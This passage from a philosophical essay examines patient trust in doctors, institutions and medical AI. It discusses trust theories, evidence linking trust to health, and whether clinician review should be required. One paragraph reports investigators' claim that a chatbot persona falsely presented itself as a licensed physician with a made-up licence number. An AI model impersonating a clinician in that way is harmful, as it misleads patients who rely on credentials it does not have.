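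The law often imposes a fiduciary duty on people with this kind of power, which means they must use their power over another person's interests for that person's benefit. Trustees owe this duty to beneficiaries, and lawyers owe it to clients. A car dealer may push the model with the highest profit margin, because the buyer can compare prices and walk away. The woman can't shop for a diagnosis in the same way, so her doctor must recommend the drug that suits her best, even if another one would pay the clinic more.

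Courts differ on how far doctors are fiduciaries. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court heard the case of a doctor who had developed a commercial cell line from a patient's tissue without telling him. The court held that a physician must disclose research and financial interests that could affect medical judgment.

A doctor owes this loyalty whether or not the patient trusts her. A patient who arrives unconscious by ambulance doesn't trust the surgeon, but the surgeon may still treat him very well. The patient's vulnerability therefore shows that he needs a trustworthy doctor, but further evidence is needed to show that his care gets worse if he doesn't trust her.

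### Goodwill, self-interest or commitment

Most philosophers agree that trusting a doctor involves relying on her competence and her willingness to help, while accepting some risk that she will let you down. They disagree about what else it involves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains.

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. As a first approximation, she defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Immanuel Kant's neighbors told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they relied on his routine and not on his goodwill. Similarly, a patient would be annoyed if her pharmacy ran out of tablets, but she would feel betrayed if she learned that her doctor had chosen the drug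 to please a sales representative.

Goodwill matters because a trusted person has discretion. Baier (1991), in *Trust*, wrote that to trust people is to let them decide how best to advance one's welfare, and to wait a while before demanding that they account for their decisions. The woman, for example, lets her doctor choose the dose. But discretion has limits. Baier's example is a babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple. She may mean well, but nobody entrusted her with that decision. A doctor who phoned the woman's son about her diagnosis without asking her would make the same mistake.

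In her early work, Karen Jones also based trust on optimism about the other person's goodwill and competence, but she added an expectation that the trusted person will be "favorably moved by the thought" that someone is counting on her. This expectation explains why trust can be unwelcome. A cardiologist may wish a neighbor well without wanting to manage her heart condition. The neighbor's own doctor, however, should treat her reliance on him as a reason to return her call about a nosebleed.

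Jones later abandoned this account. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the account is too narrow, since patients often trust brusque surgeons who forget their names. If goodwill also covers conscientiousness and every other decent motive, she thought, it becomes a "meaningless catchall".

In Russell Hardin's account, trustworthiness doesn't require kindness. He thought that trustworthy people want a relationship to continue and therefore make the other person's interests part of their own, which he called encapsulated interest. A family doctor who hopes to keep a patient for twenty years has this motive, but a temporary doctor who will never see the patient again has much less of it.

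The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this describes reliability rather than trustworthiness. Its example is a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he enjoys daydreaming about them. They can rely on him while that motive lasts, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew about it. A medical parallel would be a doctor who is attentive to a well-insured patient because she brings him money. She gets good care until her interests conflict with his income, perhaps over a test she doesn't need.

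On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and will do it, whatever their motive. If Hawley's partner merely gets used to her cooking dinner every night, he may be disappointed when she stops, but she hasn't broken a commitment. A doctor who accepts a woman as a patient does take on a commitment to her, whether or not he likes her. The account can also explain why a patient distrusts a doctor when she believes he has a commitment to take her pain seriously but won't do so.

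Andrew Kirton objects to Hawley with the example of a sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank. The officers were fairly safe in lifeboats, so the sailor trusted the navy's rescuers to ignore their duty to save officers first. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. Similarly, a patient might trust her doctor to keep her in the hospital another night, even though the doctor has promised the managers that the bed will be free.

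Hawley's account probably fits modern medicine best, because patients deal with many clinicians whose motives they will never learn, such as an anesthetist they meet for five minutes. But a commitment to treat someone properly is vague, and the doctor has to work out what it requires. A doctor who cares about a patient seems more likely to ask what she takes for her knee, or which outcome she fears most. Baier's account captures this better. Whether a patient could ever trust an AI system, rather than merely rely on it, also depends in part on how demanding the account of trust is.

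### Trusting the right doctors

None of these philosophers thinks that more trust is always better. The philosopher Onora O'Neill writes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life." Her example is the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She thinks people should aim to trust only the trustworthy. A campaign that raised patients' trust in careless doctors would expose more patients to them.

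This advice is hard for a patient to follow, because she needs a doctor for the medical knowledge she lacks, and without that knowledge she can't easily judge one. The woman can tell whether her doctor listens, but she can't easily tell whether he has kept up with the research on blood thinners. Licensing exams, second opinions and complaint procedures give her grounds for trust that don't depend on her own medical knowledge. But if she checked every decision, she would no longer be trusting him, since trust involves leaving someone some freedom.

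Baier proposed a test for trust that doesn't require medical knowledge. Roughly, a trust relationship is sound if it would survive each side learning what the other relies on to keep it going. A patient's trust would usually pass if it is based on the doctor's concern for her patients, but it would fail if it lasts only because the patient doesn't know that a drug company pays the doctor.

### What trust is worth apart from its effects

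Baier wrote that the belief that others mean us well is good in itself, as well as for what it brings. On this view, the woman would lose something by distrusting her doctor even if she got the same tablets and had the same risk of a stroke. Some philosophers add that trusting people is a way of respecting them, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this line of thought speculative and notes that the value presumably disappears if the trust is unjustified.

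This gives defenders of premise 1 a reason to value trust that no medical trial could refute, but it doesn't establish how much the woman should give up for it. She might gladly wait longer to see a doctor she trusts, and be much less willing to accept a higher chance of losing her speech, as her father lost his. Baier also warned that a pleasant climate of trust can hide exploitation for a long time, and gave traditional marriage and paternalistic companies as examples.

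Trust is also useful because it lets people cooperate without constantly checking on each other and learn things they could never find out alone. Severely ill people may need it most, because they are often too weak to insist on their rights or enforce a contract. The woman might mention the ibuprofen only to a doctor she trusts not to scold her. She also has to keep taking the blood thinner on days when she feels well.

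### Does trust improve health?

Most researchers who test for such effects measure trust with questionnaires about whether a patient believes her doctor is honest, competent and on her side. According to *Measuring trust in one's physician*, much of this work draws on Anderson and Dedrick, who defined trust as a belief that the physician's words and actions are credible and can be relied upon. A patient who trusts her physician in this sense believes he will act in her best interest, so the definition is closer to Baier's account than to Hawley's.

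Mark Hall and colleagues argued in 2001 that trust differs from satisfaction because trust concerns the future and has an emotional basis. A patient may be happy with her last appointment and still hesitate to let the same doctor operate on her. Trust and satisfaction are hard to separate in practice, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

The most useful summary is *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, by Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017). It pooled 47 studies with 34,817 participants, most of them in North America, and calculated the correlation between trust and different outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

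| Outcome | Studies | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 47 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| All self-rated outcomes | 42 | 0.30 | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Patient satisfaction | 15 | 0.57 | 0.49 to 0.64 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.18 | 0.14 to 0.22 |
| Health behavior, such as taking medicine | 21 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Symptoms | 13 | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.22 |
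| Ratings by an observer, such as a diagnosis | 2 | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.36 |
| Objective measures, such as blood pressure | 15 | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.03 |

The overall correlation of 0.24 means that differences in trust account for about 6 percent of the variation in outcomes, and even this is probably an overestimate. Satisfaction has by far the strongest correlation with trust, and people who trust their doctor would tend to say they are satisfied. The correlations were also smaller in better studies, and the results showed signs of upward bias. Trust showed no relationship with objective measures.

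That null result doesn't quite rule out a physical benefit from trust. Suppose trust lowers blood pressure only by getting patients to take their tablets, and taking tablets correlates at 0.2 with lower blood pressure. Since trust correlates at 0.14 with health behavior, its correlation with lower blood pressure would be about 0.14 × 0.2, or 0.03. This is at the edge of the confidence interval, so the pooled studies could easily have missed an effect of that size. A benefit might also take years to appear, and most of the studies measured trust and health at the same time.

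Measuring trust and health outcomes at the same time also makes it hard to tell whether trust improves outcomes. Patients who feel better may come to trust the doctor who treated them, and optimistic people may report both more trust and fewer symptoms. Only four of the studies measured trust first. They found a similar correlation of 0.23, but the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.45, which includes zero, so they are weak evidence.

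Randomized trials would be more convincing. Birkhäuer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of 13 such trials, which linked the patient-clinician relationship to better outcomes. But training a doctor to listen may improve her diagnoses as well as her patients' trust, so these trials can't isolate the effect of trust. Few trials have targeted trust itself. According to *Meeting the challenges of the 21st century*, research on trust and treatment outcomes long consisted mainly of one-time surveys and interviews, with a handful of studies that tested an intervention.

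Later work mostly supports a link between trust and behavior. Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed 443,455 American adults between 2020 and 2024. In 2023, about 86 percent of those with "a lot" of trust in physicians and hospitals said they had been vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with 68 percent of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income and similar factors, the odds of being vaccinated were almost five times as high for people with a lot of trust as for people with none. The ratio fell to about two after further adjustment for trust in scientists and in people generally, so much of the apparent effect of trusting doctors may come from a more trusting outlook.

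Perlis and colleagues also followed unvaccinated people from one survey to the next. Those who started with a lot of trust had about two to four times the adjusted odds of being vaccinated by the second survey. This is better evidence that trust leads to vaccination because the trust came first, though people who trust doctors may differ in other ways.

The same gap between behavior and physical results appears in diabetes. *Sociodemographic determinants and the age-education interaction in trust in physicians* summarizes research in which patients with type 2 diabetes who trusted their physicians followed treatment plans more closely, but the direct link between trust and blood sugar was less consistent.

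On this evidence, premise 1 is too strong if "good care" means only fewer strokes and lower blood pressure. The evidence gives reasonable support to a weaker version, that trust makes patients somewhat more likely to follow advice and much more likely to value the care they get. Following advice could matter a great deal for the woman, because a blood thinner stops protecting her soon after she stops taking it.

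### Trust in a doctor, the profession and the system

A patient can trust her own doctor and distrust the hospital. *Development of abbreviated measures to assess patient trust in a physician* (Dugan, Trachtenberg and Hall, 2005) presents separate five-question scales for trust in a physician, a health insurer and the medical profession. In a Croatian survey, *Trust in the Healthcare System and Physicians in Croatia*, 58.7 percent of respondents trusted the health care system, 65.6 percent thought physicians could be trusted, and 78.3 percent trusted their own family physician.

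Trust in a hospital may not be the same kind of attitude as trust in a clinician. Hawley argued in *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017) that the difference between being trustworthy and being merely reliable matters less for organizations than for individuals. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes that Hawley shifted the burden of proof onto those who believe in group trust, but defends the idea. If Hawley is right, reliability may be all that matters in a hospital, even though a patient still wants more than that from her doctor.

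These distinctions affect how to read the fall in American trust. In surveys by Perlis and colleagues, the share of adults with a lot of trust in physicians and hospitals fell from 71.5 percent in April 2020 to 40.1 percent in January 2024, with declines in every demographic group they examined. In the newest national poll, conducted in June by Gallup (2026), 28 percent of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the medical system as a whole, down from 32 percent a year earlier and 51 percent in 2020. This was a new low, according to Axios' *America's trust in institutions keeps tanking* (2026).

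Both comparisons start from an unusual time. Gallup's figure was 36 percent in 2019 and jumped when the pandemic began, so it has fallen 8 points from its level before COVID-19, compared with 23 points from its pandemic high. Perlis and colleagues also changed their question after August 2022, from whether physicians and hospitals would do the right thing about the coronavirus outbreak to whether they would do what is right in general. When 4,001 people answered both versions, their answers matched fairly closely, but one version could still have produced higher trust overall.

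In the 2023 surveys, 47 percent of respondents had "some" trust in physicians and hospitals, and fewer than 3 percent had none. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* lists backlash against COVID-19 policies among the causes of the decline in confidence in the medical system, but Republicans and Democrats now differ little in their confidence in it. Confidence differs more by age. About 34 percent of people aged 55 and over are confident in the system, compared with 20 percent of those under 35.

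Gallup didn't ask patients whether they trust their own doctors, so its result can't show that they have stopped doing so. Still, distrust of the system may spread to individual doctors. *A model of contributors to a trusting patient-physician relationship* calls trust in institutions and in physicians generally "social trust", and notes that researchers believe it influences trust between two people. A patient meeting a doctor for the first time has little else to base their trust on.

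### Patients who don't have this relationship

The doctors' associations tend to describe a patient and a physician who know each other, but many patients have no regular doctor. They see whoever is on duty at an urgent care clinic, or have a prescription renewed by someone who glanced at their record and never spoke to them. *Measuring trust in one's physician* distinguishes trust from dependence, which arises when the risk is high and the patient lacks the familiarity that trust requires. Many emergency patients are dependent in this sense.

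Some patients have good reason to be wary of their doctors. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Trusting the study's doctors left the men worse off, because the doctors deceived them about their condition and withheld treatment, even after penicillin had become standard. *Trust in Institutions and Governance* (2020) argues that distrust can be warranted, especially for members of groups that have faced oppression.

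Perlis and colleagues found lower trust in 2023 among Black people, women, rural residents, and people with less income or education. They also asked people to explain their level of trust in doctors and hospitals, and used a language model to sort 200 answers from the least trusting. The most common complaint, at 35 percent, was that money came before patients. Another 27.5 percent mentioned poor care or negligence, and 4.5 percent mentioned discrimination or bias. Many of these people doubted the loyalty that a fiduciary duty is supposed to guarantee, though their answers don't show how often doctors put money first.

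Defenders of premise 1 can reply that they are describing what patients are owed. If a Black patient has good reason to distrust a clinic, the clinic should become more trustworthy, and if a rural patient has no doctor, the state should find her one. This is a fair reply to the charge of idealization, but it is less helpful to a patient who needs treatment this month and whose only realistic alternative to an AI system may be a clinician she has never met, or no clinician at all.

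A rule requiring clinician review may protect only one kind of trust. It would guarantee that a licensed professional had judged the woman's case, and she might have good grounds to trust that person as a member of a profession with duties toward her. But she might never meet the reviewer, in which case the rule would not give her the relationship that the Texas Medical Association's Philip Bernard fears losing.

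## Whether an AI system can be trusted or only relied on

A patient who never meets the clinician reviewing her case may deal only with the software. According to premise 2, she can't trust the software in the sense that matters, however accurate it is, and can only rely on it, as she does on her bathroom scales. Hatherley (2020) gives an influential argument for this view in *Limits of trust in medical AI*.

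### How more accurate AI could weaken trust

Hatherley starts with a concession. If AI remains a tool like a stethoscope or a thermometer, he expects little effect on trust, because patients will still trust the doctor who interprets the output. He worries about systems that outdo doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and the choice of treatment. From there the argument has four steps:

1. When an AI system is more accurate than a doctor at these tasks, the doctor ought to defer to it.
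2. The patient then depends on the AI system, because the doctor is no longer the authority on what is wrong with her or what would help.
3. An AI system has no goodwill toward her and can't bear obligations, so she can rely on it but can't trust it.
4. The more her care depends on AI in place of clinicians, the less trust it contains.

Hatherley draws the duty to defer from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who argue that a practitioner should treat a more accurate source as an expert. He adds that AI can reduce medical error only if doctors usually give its output more weight than their own intuitions. In 2020 he had little evidence that AI was more accurate than doctors. The review he cited found that AI matched clinicians at some diagnostic tasks, but only 14 of the 31,587 articles it found had tested both on the same data. If Emanuel and his coauthors are right about current systems,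 doctors now have much more reason to defer.

Hatherley compares a burglar with a patient to show that trust is more than reliance. Stan, the burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at 9 a.m. and return at 7 p.m. every Monday for a month, and he relies on her to do it again, as Kant's neighbors relied on his routine. Brendan, the patient, has a painful chronic illness and trusts Dr. Smith, who has looked after him for 15 years. When his pain gets worse, he makes an appointment, confident that she will help.

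Hatherley explains the difference between trust and reliance using the accounts of Baier, Jones and Hardin, on which a trusted person must have the right motives. He thinks AI systems have no motives. Hardin wrote that he would not trust a fully programmed automaton even if its program served his interests. On other accounts, to trust people is to expect them to do what they ought to do. Hatherley thinks AI systems can't be trusted in this sense either. If a system's wrong diagnosis killed a patient, people would blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital, and it would be odd to blame the software.

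The argument is weakest where it infers that a doctor who defers to AI on facts loses the patient's trust. Doctors already defer to laboratories about potassium levels and to radiologists about scans without losing their patients' trust. The doctor treating the woman with atrial fibrillation could accept the software's estimate of her stroke risk and still find out about the ibuprofen and ask which outcome she fears most. Hatherley could answer that a recommended treatment makes up far more of the decision than a laboratory result does. That answer is convincing when the doctor has nothing to add to the recommendation, and more so when no doctor is involved.

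### Definitions of trust that include machines

Andrea Ferrario and colleagues replied to Hatherley with a different definition of trust, which Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical debate. Under this definition, a doctor's reliance on a system becomes "simple trust" when she has seen enough good results to stop checking its recommendations. If she also considers the system trustworthy, she has "paradigmatic trust". Neither kind requires the system to have motives.

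Durán and Pozzi doubt that simple trust differs from reliance, since people often rely on things without monitoring them. A patient, for example, doesn't inspect the bridge she crosses on the way to the clinic. Simple trust also depends only on the attitude of the person who trusts, so a doctor who had stopped checking a dangerous system would have it too, and that would look a lot like automation bias. Ferrario and colleagues have identified a real attitude that people take toward machines, but Hatherley never denied that doctors might stop checking them.

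In *Intentional machines*, Georg Starke and colleagues argue that technology reflects the intentions of the people who design it, so a patient can judge an AI system by its reliability, competence and intentions. Durán and Pozzi explain the idea with an example that Starke and colleagues borrow from the sociologist Bruno Latour. The "Berlin key" can't come out of the lock until the user has locked the door, so it helps enforce a rule set by whoever chose the lock. If a prescribing system has intentions only in this sense, a patient who asks about them is asking about the intentions of the company behind it.

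Kelp and Simion (2025) define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and argue that AI systems can have obligations. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, explain that these obligations come from a system's functions, which depend on what its designer intended and on its history of successful performance. Just as a heart ought to pump blood, a diagnostic system ought to diagnose correctly. Song and colleagues cite the philosopher Carter, who questions whether something without consciousness or intentions can have obligations as a person does.

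A system's function may also conflict with the patient's interests. Suppose a company designs its software to recommend whichever adequate blood thinner earns the company the most. The software would do what its designer intended while recommending the wrong drug for some patients. Kelp and Simion could reply that the purposes of medicine place further obligations on any system used in it. But if the software failed to meet those obligations, it is still hard to see what the patient could demand from the software itself.

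### Is reliability all that matters?

Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies more bluntly. He points out that at least one account of trust, by Mark Coeckelbergh, does apply to artificial agents, but he doesn't think much depends on this. He accepts that current AI can't be trustworthy if trust requires motives, and asks why anyone should mind. He compares the complaint to criticizing a beloved vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Mainz cares most about whether a system's outputs are accurate and consistent, and he argues that doctors ought to follow its recommendations if it does better than they do, all things considered.

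Mainz's point is persuasive for narrow tasks. If software reads the woman's heart recording correctly, she gains nothing from it having goodwill. Choosing her treatment is different because the choice depends on what counts as a good result. A system that treats a stroke and a major bleed as equally bad might be very reliable by its own measure and still give her the wrong advice. Developers could build a system that asks about her fears and test how well it uses her answer, and Mainz's point would then apply to that system.

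Goodwill also matters in situations that no one tested. A doctor who cares about her patient may notice a bruise on the patient's arm and ask about it, even if no protocol tells her to. A record of reliability also covers only the version of the software that produced it. If the company later changes the software to increase revenue, last year's accuracy is poor evidence about this year's advice. A doctor, by contrast, is supposed to stay loyal to her patients when her financial incentives change. Patients who rely on software therefore need someone to keep it reliable.

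Mainz also rejects Hatherley's claim that trusting a clinician gives the clinician a moral obligation. In his counterexample, a doctor, Jones, and his patient, Smith, are both Jehovah's Witnesses, while Smith's wife, Clara, is an atheist. Jones tells Smith that he will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith refuses, and says he trusts Jones not to tell Clara that the option exists. Jones accepts this trust and keeps quiet, and Smith dies. On Hatherley's view, Jones was morally obliged to keep the secret, which Mainz finds implausible, although he accepts that Jones may have had a legal duty of confidentiality.

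Many doctors would say that Jones had a moral duty of confidentiality, but they would probably trace it to his role. He would have had the same duty if Smith had never said that he trusted him. Mainz is therefore probably right that trust doesn't create obligations by itself. This does little to help the case for trusting AI, because Hatherley can restate his argument without claiming that it does. Doctors have obligations to their patients from the start, and trusting patients count on them to meet those obligations. Software has no such obligations, unless Kelp and Simion are right.

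### Believing results that nobody can trace

If reliability is what matters, doctors need a way to recognize it in systems whose workings they can't follow. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can do this without seeing inside the system. Developers often try to make an opaque system transparent by adding a second program that shows, for example, which features of a mole led to a diagnosis of melanoma. But the second program may be as opaque as the first, in which case it would need explaining too, and its pictures may misrepresent what the first one did.

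Their alternative is "computational reliabilism". A doctor is justified in believing a system's results if the system is a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma take over a more formal version:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky so far)

Their example is a hypothetical program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. A nurse who can't follow the calculation is still justified in believing that a dose is right if there is good evidence that dose-AI is reliable. The evidence can come from four places:

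- **Verification and validation:** developers compare the program's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis:** they check whether a result reflects the disease or is an artifact of the model.
- **Track record:** they look at how earlier systems and methods of this kind have worked in practice.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the system and its results.

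The formula implies that a reliable system is a better bet than a lucky one, but not how reliable a system must be before a doctor should act on its advice. Good average performance also doesn't ensure good performance for a particular kind of patient. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients take painkillers that aren't in their records. If a system gives safe advice for 30 of these 50 and 945 of the other 950, its advice is safe 97.5 percent of the time overall but only 60 percent of the time for patients like the woman taking ibuprofen. If her doctor knew about the painkillers, the overall figure would give the doctor little reason to believe the advice in her case.

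In later work with Pozzi, Durán raised similar problems. They ask whether doctors may keep relying on a generally accurate cancer system after it has classified one patient with cancer as healthy. They also warn of a "tyranny of the few", in which the few indicators that happen to be available determine whether a system counts as reliable. These problems are good reasons to demand more evidence, broken down by type of patient, but not to demand transparency, since a doctor could follow every step of a calculation and still not know that the patient's record was missing a drug.

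Durán and Jongsma don't think justified belief is enough for action. Suppose an algorithm correctly finds that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups could say they were putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that people must stay involved in such decisions to weigh the risks. Their example shows that someone must make the value judgment, but a hospital could make it in advance, in a protocol that parents can question, without having a doctor review every alert.

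A 2026 conference paper, *Trust Over Time*, finds that doctors can usually assess an AI system's reliability in a particular case only afterward, whereas a patient can trust a clinician beforehand because of the clinician's role and apparent goodwill. The patient can't know in advance that the clinician's diagnosis is correct either, but the clinician, unlike the software, has a duty to respond if it turns out to be wrong.

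Patients can wrongly trust or distrust AI, as they can doctors, and either mistake can be fatal. A patient may follow a bad system because it is well advertised, or reject an accurate one because he dislikes the company that made it. A patient who picks a well-tested system only because its app is convenient has been lucky, and could pick a dangerous one next time for the same reason.

### Trusting the makers and the hospital

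Several philosophers think that people who say they trust an AI system really trust the people behind it. According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop holds that trust in AI is trust in those who develop, deploy and use it. In *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship*, Igoumenidis and Velonaki (2026) likewise say this trust is in a system's designers and in the organizations and clinicians who use it. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson supports talking this way on practical grounds, because companies could otherwise escape blame by treating their software as the responsible party.

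The philosopher Philip Nickel takes a middle position. He says a doctor trusts a system when she gives it discretion over a question, such as which patients are likely to need intensive care after surgery, and expects it to work as it should. In his view, its designers are obliged to make it work. Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves it unclear whether she trusts the system or its designers. They also see a difficulty for Sutrop, because engineers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. That difficulty doesn't seem fatal, since parents can trust a school without thinking that the principal can predict what every teacher will say, as long as the principal watches for problems and deals with them.

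The woman with atrial fibrillation knows nothing about the engineers who built the software, so her trust in them would be close to blind. She knows more about her clinic. Lancaster University's *Configuring ethical AI in healthcare* points out that patients in a doctor's office trust the person with the stethoscope, not just anyone in the room, because that person is backed by training, regulation and equipment. On this view, her trust in a clinician already depends heavily on institutions, and a clinic that tests its software carefully can give her similar grounds for trust.

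Song and colleagues have tried to work out how these parts fit together. Their "network account" assesses the technology, its developers, the professionals who use it and the legal system around it. The AI may be merely reliable while the network as a whole is trustworthy. Each attribute, such as reliability or transparency, gets a score *a*, and a function *u* converts the score into a value suited to that attribute. The trustworthiness of the network is then

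V = u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₘ(aₘ)

but only if every high-priority attribute reaches a minimum. If one falls short, the network counts as untrustworthy, however well it does on the rest.

Song and colleagues test the method on two imaginary systems for detecting breast cancer. One is about 95 percent accurate, but its developers show no clear commitment to fairness or transparency, the doctors lack training and there are no settled rules on liability. The other is less than 70 percent accurate but has open, conscientious developers and good liability rules. Song and colleagues judge both untrustworthy, and rank the inaccurate one lower because they put reliability first. They concede that different parameters could reverse the ranking and that the minimums are somewhat arbitrary, so the formula adds less precision than it appears to. Setting minimums is still sensible, because high accuracy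 shouldn't excuse a company that takes no responsibility for its product, nor should good intentions excuse a product that misses cancers.

Some hospitals don't deserve trust either. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) reject Hawley's view that an organization's trustworthiness is simply its reliability. They argue that patients can justifiably distrust a hospital that lacks a commitment it should have, such as a commitment to treat all of them properly. Patients with nowhere else to go may also have to rely on a hospital they distrust.

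De Proost and Pozzi's main example is NarxCare, a system widely used in the United States to score patients' risk of misusing opioids. Patients with a high score have no effective way to clear their records or find out what raised it, and clinicians may believe the score over patients' own accounts of their pain. De Proost and Pozzi call this "institutional opacity" because it comes from bureaucracy and jargon as well as from the algorithm. Having a clinician review the score wouldn't necessarily help. If the clinician believes it and refuses the painkiller, the patient still has good reason to distrust the hospital.

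Because the word "trust" covers so many attitudes, some ethicists prefer to do without it. *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* found that 19 of 33 papers discussed trust in AI or in the institutions using it, but found no explicit definitions of trust in them. Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* (2022) that efforts to increase public trust are at best ineffective and may be dangerous, because trust leaves people exposed. They want governments to focus on making reliance safe through strong, enforceable rules. Trust might then develop because the institutions had earned it.

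This is good advice for regulators, and it fits O'Neill's warning against pursuing trust for its own sake, but it works less well for patients. Rules can't anticipate everything that will matter to the woman, and she will still need someone with the discretion to deal with the rest. Reliance is also safe only if regulators enforce the rules, so patients depend on another institution that may not deserve their trust.

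### AI that talks and acts

Hatherley's examples in 2020 were systems that read images or predict hospital readmissions. Patients can now talk to software that asks how they feel and offers to check on them tomorrow. According to *Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (2026), some philosophers think that people trust those who appear trustworthy and are "good players in the social game", in Coeckelbergh's phrase, without first evaluating their character or concern. On this view, conversational AI can meet the standard for trust.

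Trust may well often start this way, but premise 1 was about well-placed trust, and fraudsters can also play the role well. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued the company behind the chatbot platform Character.AI. ICT&health's *The psychology of trust in health chatbots* (2026) reports that, according to investigators, a chatbot persona named "Emilie" falsely claimed a medical degree, seven years of clinical experience and an active Pennsylvania license, and gave a made-up license number. If they are right, the persona showed many of the signs that lead patients to trust a doctor, without the training or duties behind them.

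*Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes a possible gap between what users think a chatbot company owes them and what it actually owes them. Human-like cues affect how much people trust a chatbot, and experiments have found people relying on inaccurate medical advice. Clinicians may have fiduciary duties, but general-purpose chatbot companies have no settled equivalent, and it is still unclear whether users believe they do. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explores designing conversational agents as "digital fiduciaries". Critics of such ideas warn that talk of loyalty can hide a company's power and conflicts of interest. An enforceable duty of loyalty would give patients a better reason to trust the company, though it would not show that the software cares about them.

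Promises raise a similar problem. According to Song and colleagues, the Confucian virtue of *xìn*, or trustworthiness, includes knowing when not to keep one's word. Someone who promised to help a friend should reconsider after learning that the friend has committed murder. Song and colleagues accept that language models can imitate verbal commitments, but they think *xìn* also requires ethical understanding. If a chatbot promises to check on the woman after her first week on a blood thinner and doesn't, she may feel let down, but she could hold only the company to the promise.

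Hatherley's claim that AI lacks motivation entirely is harder to defend for systems that act. A system that manages the woman's treatment for months, works toward a stable dose and changes its plan when a blood test comes back abnormal at least behaves as if it had a goal. It also has the kind of discretion that Baier thought trust involves. But a system can have a goal without having goodwill. Hardin wouldn't trust his automaton even though it pursued his interests, because he wanted to be taken into account for his own sake.

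A skeptic might ask how anyone could tell whether a machine meets that standard, and whether doctors always meet it. As AI systems come to behave more like conscientious people, premise 2 will depend more on claims about their inner lives that patients can't check. For now, premise 2 is fairly secure if trust requires real goodwill or moral responsibility, but much weaker if reliable service to the patient's interests is enough.

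### Why premise 2 doesn't require review of every decision

Even if premise 2 is true and the woman can't trust any AI system, she might still trust a cardiologist who uses one. To argue from premise 2 for clinician review, defenders also need to claim that her trust in the cardiologist can't extend to decisions the cardiologist didn't personally check.

The implanted defibrillator is a counterexample from ordinary medicine. It detects a dangerous heart rhythm and delivers a shock within seconds, without anyone's approval. The device has no goodwill, and the shock can matter more than any prescription. Patients can reasonably accept it because they trust the cardiologist who recommended it, chose its settings and provides their follow-up care. People don't generally think this trust requires a doctor to approve each shock.

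Defenders of review could reply that a defibrillator has one narrow job and must act immediately, whereas choosing a blood thinner involves the patient's values and can usually wait a day. This distinction is fair, but it concerns which decisions are suitable to delegate, and premise 2 is equally true of both machines. The distinction is also a stronger reason for the woman to talk with a doctor before she first starts a blood thinner than for a doctor to approve each routine renewal.

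*Why care resists coding* similarly distinguishes between AI that assists clinicians, AI that comes between them and their patients, and AI that replaces part of their personal work with patients. Its ethical objections are mainly to replacement, and it accepts that assistance may be compatible with traditional care if people remain clearly accountable. The Council of Europe's *Concluding remarks* also suggest that AI may have little effect on the trustworthiness of care if it only complements professionals with fiduciary duties, but that the effect is harder to predict when AI largely replaces human expertise.

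Buhr, Onder and colleagues argue that patients can't check an opaque system themselves, which creates a "reliability gap", so the doctor has to act as a proxy they can trust. They argue that trust in the doctor therefore becomes more essential as AI becomes more autonomous, and that this role may overburden doctors. Their argument is a good reason to keep a clinician involved, but a proxy is useful only if she has good grounds for vouching for the system. Test results and audits may give her better grounds than reading recommendations one at a time.

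The woman could therefore have good reason to trust a cardiologist who lets software renew her blood thinner, if the cardiologist has studied how the software fails, made sure its questions cover painkillers, and told her whom to call about a nosebleed. She would have less reason to trust one who signs every renewal without reading it.

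## Who answers when AI-assisted care does harm

When a cardiologist signs renewals without reading them, the patient still has a person to complain about. Premise 3 is that someone must answer to the patient for each consequential decision, and that an AI system can't. The claim about AI is hard to dispute for now, because software has no money to pay damages and no license to lose. But answering to a patient involves several things, and most of them don't require a human to have made the decision.

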